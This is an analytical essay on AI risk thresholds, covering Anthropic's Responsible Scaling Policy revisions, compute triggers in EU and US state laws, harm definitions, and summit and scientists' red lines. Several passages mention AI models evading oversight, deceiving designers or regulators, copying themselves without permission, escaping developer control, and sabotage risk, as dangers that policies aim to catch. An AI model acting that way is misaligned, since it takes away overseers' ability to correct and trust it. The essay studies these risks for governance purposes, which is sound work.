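Anthropic published four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the first 29 months and five more in the next five months. Some revisions only corrected unclear wording, and the company argues that it has to learn from experience. But several changed a requirement just as it was about to apply. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first applied the standard to a model. Karnofsky thinks protecting against sophisticated insiders was unrealistic in the time available, which supports the change but also suggests that the company had promised more than it could deliver.

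AI research is a clearer example. Until February 2026, the next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks from models with harmful aims. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with the more demanding one about the pace of progress.

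The company had already promised to report on sabotage risk for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and despite the uncertainty it published a report for Opus 4.6 on the same day. As with biology in 2025, it took a precaution without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. But in 2025 the precaution was tied to a firm threshold, and this time the threshold disappeared.

### From promises to recommendations

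The largest change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic removed what Williams and Freund read as a promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. The company had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks acceptable.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to some measures regardless of what others do, such as maintaining at least ASL-3 protections for models above the chemical and biological thresholds. It moves more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. These include a security standard intended to stop even states from stealing a model's weights, and a "strong argument" that a model above a given threshold will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will strive to advance these recommendations but does not commit to following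 them if others do not.

Anthropic has partly replaced its old promises with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that are "ambitious but achievable" but not binding. In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, the company assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use, and explains its decisions to continue. Mowshowitz, one of the company's more persistent critics, admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because they contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

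Karnofsky explains the change mainly by how hard the old requirements would have been to meet. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights against states by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could either attempt very ambitious projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope that models would not cross the thresholds soon.

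He also believes that burdensome requirements distorted the company's assessments. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would lead to a pause, evaluators have a reason to find that it hasn't. Any company that sets a strict threshold and controls its own tests would face the same pressure, including OpenAI with its "Critical" levels.

Karnofsky wanted these policies mainly to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators practices they could copy, and build a common understanding of the risks. He never saw a voluntary pause as their main purpose. His best example of success is the effort to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with weapons. Researchers had to build new filters, engineers had to run them efficiently, and sales staff and partners had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He doubts that Anthropic would have achieved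 as much without a written requirement, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

This is some of the best evidence that a threshold can change a company's behaviour, though it comes from someone who helped run the policy. It also suggests a limit, because the threshold worked when the required safeguards were difficult but possible, but Anthropic rewrote the policy when the safeguards seemed impossible without a long delay.

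### How rivals' conduct enters the rules

The three leading companies now all tie their safeguards to what other developers do. Google DeepMind, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, says its framework would effectively reduce risks to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem, and OpenAI accounts for rivals by considering marginal risk.

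OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable protections. The company must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

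A small calculation shows why such a clause is both tempting and dangerous. Suppose 100 criminals want help with an attack, and two companies offer equally capable models. The first company's safeguards stop 99 per cent of them and the second's stop 60 per cent. If everyone tries both models and the safeguards fail independently, about 41 get help (1 − 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.406). Google DeepMind's point is that society is still badly protected despite the first company's excellent safeguards.

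Now suppose the first company lowers its safeguards almost to the second company's level. If the chances are still independent, about 64 criminals get help (1 − 0.60 × 0.60). But if the same 40 skilled people can defeat either company's safeguards, the change makes almost no difference. OpenAI's clause would forbid the reduction in the first case and permit it in the second. To apply the clause correctly, the company would need to know how many of the people who defeat its safeguards also defeat its rival's. It would also have a commercial reason to prefer the answer that allows cheaper safeguards.

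Under version 2, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could lower them if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund explain that it now starts from weaker requirements and adopts stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when strong evidence shows they are more effective and the cost is similar. One company's improvements could then lead Anthropic to improve its own safeguards, but if every company waited for another to move first, none would improve.

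### The dispute over the dropped promise

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0. They think that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action, they argue, while keeping it would have been a credible warning because a pause is costly. A report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptable but justifies the release would attract less attention.

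They also worry about the effect on other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's. Rivals could cite the change as a reason to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. They argue that if the company really believes no developer can act alone, it should press much harder for regulation. Anthropic could also have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

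Anthropic's old policy always contained an exception based on rivals' behaviour, but many people believed the promise to pause was binding, and the company did not correct them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. People who relied on the old promise therefore have a reason to trust the new ones less.

Williams and Freund still came to support the change on balance. They consider three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which the company believed would have left less careful developers in the lead and made it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that each model added little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints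 is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

Their argument depends heavily on the prediction that Anthropic would not have paused. They already thought a pause unlikely, so they saw little loss in dropping the promise. Someone who gave the old promise a 30 per cent chance of working would have seen a much greater loss. Karnofsky also objects to a pause partly because he thinks a company that stopped while the evidence was still ambiguous would seem to be raising a false alarm, which might make governments less willing to act later. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances.

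Anthropic's later statements fit the prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company even if other companies did not, but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. By December, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed common limits that each company could adopt, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, had responded for Anthropic with the company's own data.

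In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Critics worry most about a company disclosing an unacceptable risk in one of the new reports and releasing the model anyway. That has not happened yet, so nobody knows how governments, investors or rival companies would respond if Anthropic did it.

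## Where national laws set their numbers

Anthropic could rewrite its policy five times in five months because it needed nobody's permission. Governments usually set thresholds by legislation, which takes longer and leaves more evidence of how they chose the numbers. Their laws therefore help test whether governments that endorse the same principles choose similar thresholds.

### What the governments had already agreed

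The United States, South Korea, the United Kingdom and most EU countries have endorsed the OECD Recommendation. Its five AI principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire systems that risk causing "undue harm", but gave no figure for how much harm is undue.

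Lawmakers have borrowed wording directly from the OECD's definition of an AI system. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's law on advanced AI, defines an AI model as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The same phrase appears in the OECD's definition, the EU's AI Act and New York's law. But the OECD supplied no compute trigger, so lawmakers had to find one elsewhere.

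### The rules side by side

The table's New York entry follows the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois entry follows a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Rule | Compute trigger (FLOP) | Main duties above the trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
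| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶, and over $100 million in training costs | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
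| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Much the same as California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Much the same as New York, plus yearly outside audits of large developers | Sent to the governor in June 2026, due to take effect in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10²⁶, with other conditions | Manage risks throughout the system's life, report the results to the ministry | In force since January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |

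The EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, but a developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below that figure on other grounds, such as its number of users. The American state laws do not cover models below 10²⁶. Korea's safety duties apply only to systems above 10²⁶. According to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology, so an older design could exceed the number without incurring those duties.

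The United Kingdom and China have no comparable compute trigger. Britain relies on its existing regulators and on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. China requires providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to register those services and assess their security, regardless of how much compute went into training. Britain endorsed the OECD principles and China endorsed the G20's version, so endorsement has not reliably predicted whether a government will have a compute trigger at all.

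### Counting the arithmetic

A language model learns by processing text in small pieces called tokens and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, a parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to change the parameter takes about four more operations. This gives a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

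Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost four times the EU threshold but 38 per cent of 10²⁶.

A company that released a new model of this size in the EU today would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the other duties in the table. In California, New York, Illinois and Korea, it would have no duties tied to compute. The American executive order would not have required a report, and SB 1047 would not have covered the model. Llama 3.1 itself has until August 2027 to comply in the EU, because it was on the market before the duties began.

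The company would need about 41 trillion tokens to pass 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would also pass it, at 1.2 × 10²⁶. California would require any developer of such a model to publish a report on it and disclose critical incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would also need a safety framework. New York will require much the same from January. In South Korea, if the model met the other conditions, the developer would have to run a safety programme throughout the system's life and submit the results to the ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes this duty as part of the draft rules.

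These totals depend on what regulators count. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The EU Act's preamble also includes compute spent on generating artificial training data, which SB 53 does not mention. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for training and another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate the data, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the EU trigger, although the training run alone does not. Two governments with the same threshold could therefore cover different models.

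### Where each number came from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. The order did not explain this number, which was to apply only until the Department of Commerce defined its own technical conditions. No publicly known model had used that much compute, so the reporting duty mainly concerned the next generation of models. The order also set a threshold of 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, evidently because its drafters thought different dangers called for different thresholds.

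European negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ about six weeks later. The Commission said this figure captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The Europeans were therefore imposing duties on existing models, while the Americans wanted early notice of larger ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, training compute would cover the tenfold gap between the two triggers in about 18 months. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether to start with current models or wait for their successors. The gap still matters for developers slightly behind the leaders, whose models may fall between the two triggers for years.

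California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both had a trigger of 10²⁶, but agreement on the number did not mean agreement on what should happen above it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then set up a working group whose report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the vetoed bill a stricter version of the new one. SB 53's findings say the law aims to cover the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, but do not explain why 10²⁶ achieves this.

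New York's original bill, published on the State Senate's website, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, as SB 1047 had done. It also covered smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law omits both the cost test and the distillation provision.

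IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* describes the Korean ministry's choice of 10²⁶ over the European threshold as part of a minimalist strategy that will ensure very few models ever qualify. "Ever" is too strong if training runs keep growing as they have, because a fixed threshold would cover more models each year. The article also notes that the ministry declined to use its power to add to the list of high-risk AI systems.

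### Shared principles or copying

The wording of the American laws suggests copying. Biden's order covered models trained with a "quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". SB 53 and the amended New York law contain the same words. Newsom signed SB 53 eight months after President Trump revoked the order.

The 10²⁶ threshold spread further in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois uses the same "core regulatory template" as California and New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also largely followed the state laws' definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk. A later federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has the same threshold.

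Nine of these ten texts, which include bills and superseded versions, use 10²⁶, and only the EU's uses 10²⁵. That 90 per cent majority overstates the agreement if Biden's order was the direct or indirect source of the number in the other eight texts that use 10²⁶. In that case there were only two independent decisions, and they differed. European negotiators could have adopted the American figure, which had been public for six weeks, but chose a lower one.

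Two decisions are too few to show that principles have no influence. Without shared principles, the governments might have chosen numbers much further apart. But a simpler explanation for why the numbers are within a factor of ten is that officials on both sides were looking at the same industry. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the European threshold was half that amount and the American threshold was five times that amount.

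California law now also provides for copying. The state's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider thresholds in international standards and align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. If California and the federal government have the same trigger in 2028, it may be because SB 53 required officials to match the federal number.

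Korea and New York gave foreign regulation and a common benchmark as reasons for their choices, and neither reason depends on a principle about safety. Shared principles could still have helped indirectly, since the OECD also encourages governments to make their AI policies work together.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

American legislators have specified in law how much harm they are concerned about. These definitions mostly determine which dangers a company's safety framework must address. Whether the law covers a model depends on compute.

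| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 50 or more | $1 billion or more |
| EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act | No number | No number |

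The three state laws are almost identical. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user. New York's legislators changed this figure too, from 100 people to 50, when they adopted California's text.

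The EU defines systemic risk by its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society, without a minimum number of victims. A single death can count as a serious incident that a developer must report. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An accident that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would be far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

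None of these figures is a risk threshold, because none comes with a probability. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe, which leaves open whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths is material. Anterola and colleagues also point out that the law counts property damage per incident, not per year. If a model helped 5,000 criminals steal $1 million each in separate frauds, the $5 billion total would not meet the definition, but one attack that did $1.1 billion of damage could.

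SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can defend its model by showing that a textbook gives much the same dangerous instructions, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot does. This baseline is close to Google DeepMind's, which is a world without generative AI, and stricter than Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

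The summary of the FRONTIER Act describes the help it covers as "not otherwise publicly available". If regulators counted answers from freely downloadable models as publicly available, the Act would cover less with each new open release. Two laws with the same $1 billion figure could then treat the same model differently.

### Companies still choose the capability threshold

The state laws set the compute trigger and the size of the harm, but not the level of capability at which a company must act. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for potentially catastrophic capabilities. New York's law requires more detail but also lets the developer set the thresholds.

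The EU similarly leaves the choice to companies. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. As Stelling and colleagues explain, those that sign must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. They must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company then defines its own levels of risk, usually by capability, and its own test for whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories must therefore cover the same risks, including manipulation, for which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a threshold, but they don't have to act at the same point.

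In California, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines give companies' promises legal force, but they can also penalise caution. One developer might promise extra safeguards if a model doubles novices' success at a dangerous task, while another promises them only at a fivefold increase. If both find that their models triple novices' success and neither adds safeguards, only the first, more cautious developer has broken its framework.

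Developers can also change their commitments. SB 53 requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the new version need not be as strict. If Anthropic again replaced a threshold shortly before a model reached it, the company would have to explain the change promptly, but the law would not necessarily prevent it. Vague wording also protects developers, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

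The fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. In Europe, it could be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion, for breaching its duties under the AI Act. Bad publicity or a lawsuit after an accident may worry American companies more than the statutory penalty.

### What Congress might replace

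Federal law may eventually displace the state thresholds. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress is the larger threat to these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a June House proposal to override state AI laws, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a September Senate draft that would also override them.

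The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to House committees in July. None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026, so the state laws remain valid. SB 53 states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

The FRONTIER Act would keep the states' trigger and much of their definition of catastrophe. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for company frameworks within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their safeguards. This requirement would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years.

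The outside assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. This definition is still closer to a principle than a threshold, because the bill gives no common scale for weighing benefits against risk. An assessor who expects a model to speed up the discovery of medicines could accept a risk that a more sceptical assessor would reject.

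If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model or its release, initially for up to 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless officials made a new finding. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw models on the EU market, so on this point the bill would bring American law closer to Europe's.

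### The dispute over compute

Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because officials can apply them before anyone has tested a model. Californian officials who review SB 53 must consider whether a definition is simple, whether outsiders can verify it and whether developers can tell in advance if it covers them. Compute meets all three criteria better than any existing test of dangerous capabilities. A developer can estimate training compute from the planned size of the model, and an auditor can compare the estimate with records of chip use.

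A compute trigger also exempts most small developers. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the European trigger, costs about $14 million, so the European rule covers considerably smaller companies. As chip prices fall, more developers will gradually cross both triggers.

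The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call compute a coarse measure whose relation to capability changes as algorithms improve. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency as an example. At that rate, a capability that required 10²⁶ operations would require only 10²⁵ about 25 months later. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then miss new models that reach the same capability with less compute.

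DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how large the gains in efficiency can be. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so only those count in the formula. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1. In DeepSeek's own comparison, it did better than Llama 3.1 on most tests. A European regulator relying on compute alone would have presumed systemic risk for Llama 3.1 but not for DeepSeek-V3.

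These triggers also exclude the computation models use to reason before they answer, even though models can now reason for much longer. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, ten million tokens of reasoning take about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, while training took almost five million times as many. A user could multiply the reasoning by ten without changing the model's legal status. Yet Anterola and colleagues note that a larger token allowance can take an agent further in a cyberattack.

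Some dangerous models may also need relatively little compute because they are specialised. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 does not solve this problem, because it covers only general-purpose models trained on broad data. A system trained solely to design proteins or viruses would fall outside the law however much compute it used. Biden's order, by contrast, set a separate trigger for biological models.

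These objections weaken the case for using compute to measure danger more than the case for using it to find the companies likely to reach a danger first. Leading developers also benefit from better algorithms and usually combine them with the largest training runs, so new capabilities are likely to appear in models above the trigger before they spread to smaller ones. Toh and Jain therefore recommend much the same approach as Koessler and colleagues, using compute as a first filter and giving more weight to tests of dangerous capabilities near the frontier.

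Lawmakers still have to decide whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. They would have to raise it as training runs grow to keep following the leading developers, but lower it to keep covering models with a given dangerous ability, by two thirds a year if efficiency triples annually. The FRONTIER Act would authorise the Under Secretary to raise the threshold, but its summary mentions no power to lower it.

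## What governments did with their promises of common thresholds

Governments have set compute triggers individually, although many also promised to look for thresholds together. On 22 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to work on identifying when the risk from an AI model becomes severe. Tracking that promise is a small version of the timing test, because it shows whether governments moved towards a common threshold after a joint statement.

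### The Seoul promise

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, ministers said in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* that they planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society "to identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

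The countries that joined the agreement were Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

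The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* overstated the promise when it announced that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". The ministers had signed up to a plan to collaborate, with proposals as an ambition, so a government could produce none without breaking its promise.

The ministers did say which capabilities worried them. One was meaningful help to non-state groups in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not list cyberattacks. Companies' written thresholds were most alike on biological help to novices and least alike on cyberattacks, so the ministers' list would have helped predict the level of agreement on those two subjects. The list probably didn't cause this pattern, since Anthropic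 and OpenAI had both covered biological weapons in their 2023 frameworks. It was a poorer guide to agreement on evading oversight, which is not among the three areas that most companies' thresholds cover.

### What reached Paris

Officials did some of the preparatory work. In the summer of 2024, the OECD asked the public how risk thresholds for advanced AI should be set. In November, nine countries and the EU launched a network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco. For the network's first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, multilingual ability and hallucination. None of these is a severe risk as the ministers used the term, but practising on harmless subjects can help institutes learn why their results differ before they test dangerous ones.

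The French summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Council of the European Union had circulated to its members a few days earlier. The signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but proposed no thresholds. In *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, the Australian government presented the text as building on Seoul. It did so only by continuing the series of summits, because it did not include the threshold proposals that ministers had hoped to have ready.

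The Law Gazette reported that sixty national governments, including China's, signed. The United Kingdom and the United States refused, though both had joined the Seoul statement.

Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a fellow member of the House of Lords that the UK agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. But in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement.

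The American government gave no official reasons, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that it wanted to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also warned that countries relying on cheap technology from authoritarian states were "chaining" themselves to a master that would infiltrate their information systems, DW reported.

The two refusals show how little can be learned from whether a government signed. A researcher who coded governments as signing or not signing would group Britain with the United States, although Britain had asked for more substance and the United States had warned against too much regulation. China would move from the non-signers in Seoul to the signers in Paris, although it had said nothing about where a threshold should lie.

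### New Delhi and the United Nations

A year later, in New Delhi, 86 countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that again contained no threshold. MeriTalk contrasts its emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures" with the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, which had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety.

The American delegation openly wanted to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vance had tried to do so in Paris. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the rejection of global governance among the themes of Kratsios's speech.

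The number of countries endorsing these texts rose from 27 in Seoul to 60 in Paris and 86 in New Delhi, while the texts dropped the work on thresholds. This fits Sunstein's account of agreements on abstractions. But the hosts also invited different groups of countries, so vaguer wording may explain only part of the increase.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments, but it gave neither of them thresholds to negotiate. It asked the panel for reports that would be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe how dangerous a capability is but is not supposed to tell governments where to set thresholds.

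At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

### Scientists' red lines

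People outside government have been more specific. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed a statement with five red lines. No AI system, they wrote, should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
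- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

None of these came with a test, and the scientists said that methods for applying them still had to be developed. The first is probably the easiest to check, since evaluators can put a model in an isolated network and see whether it can copy itself. "Unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave as much room for judgement as the adjectives in companies' frameworks.

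The line on weapons shows how a red line and a capability threshold can cover the same ability but lead to different results. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model was above the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and released it with filters. The Beijing line would have ruled out this release if "system" means the model alone, but may have permitted the public version if "system" includes the filters and they work.

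The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, a question most governments have left open. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that a model would not cross a line. In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic could not show whether its models gave dangerous biological help. Under the Beijing rule, that uncertainty would have counted against release.

The Beijing line on self-improvement would work differently from Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which concerns speed. If AI systems tripled the pace of a company's research while staff approved and helped with every training run, the company would be well past Anthropic's threshold without crossing the Beijing line. A model that trained a slightly better successor without permission could cross the Beijing line without reaching Anthropic's threshold.

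The largest campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, came eighteen months later. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed it, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational and enforceable.

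The signatories did not commit to a definitive list. The organisers' examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, systems that impersonate people and systems that copy themselves. The open list made the call easier to support but left the hardest work to governments. A state can forbid AI control of nuclear launches by ordinary command, but a ban on dangerous self-copying needs an evaluation and someone to decide whether a model has failed it.

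By early December 2026, less than a month before the campaign's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign asked for. Britain hopes to agree on an AI safety text in 2027, which would be after the deadline.

### What the United States and China agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This is the clearest red line that the two leading AI powers share. Their statement included no way to verify compliance, but it identified a specific use of AI and allowed no amount of it.

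The subject also made agreement unusually easy. Keeping people in charge of missiles doesn't require either government to give up a commercial product, and neither has an obvious military reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The statement is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on a principle narrow enough to act on, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to delay releasing a valuable model.

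The two countries have not since published a threshold for AI capabilities. Their next opportunity may come this month in Miami, at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Sources quoted in the headline of The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) called the summit a "backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting".

### The White House Accord

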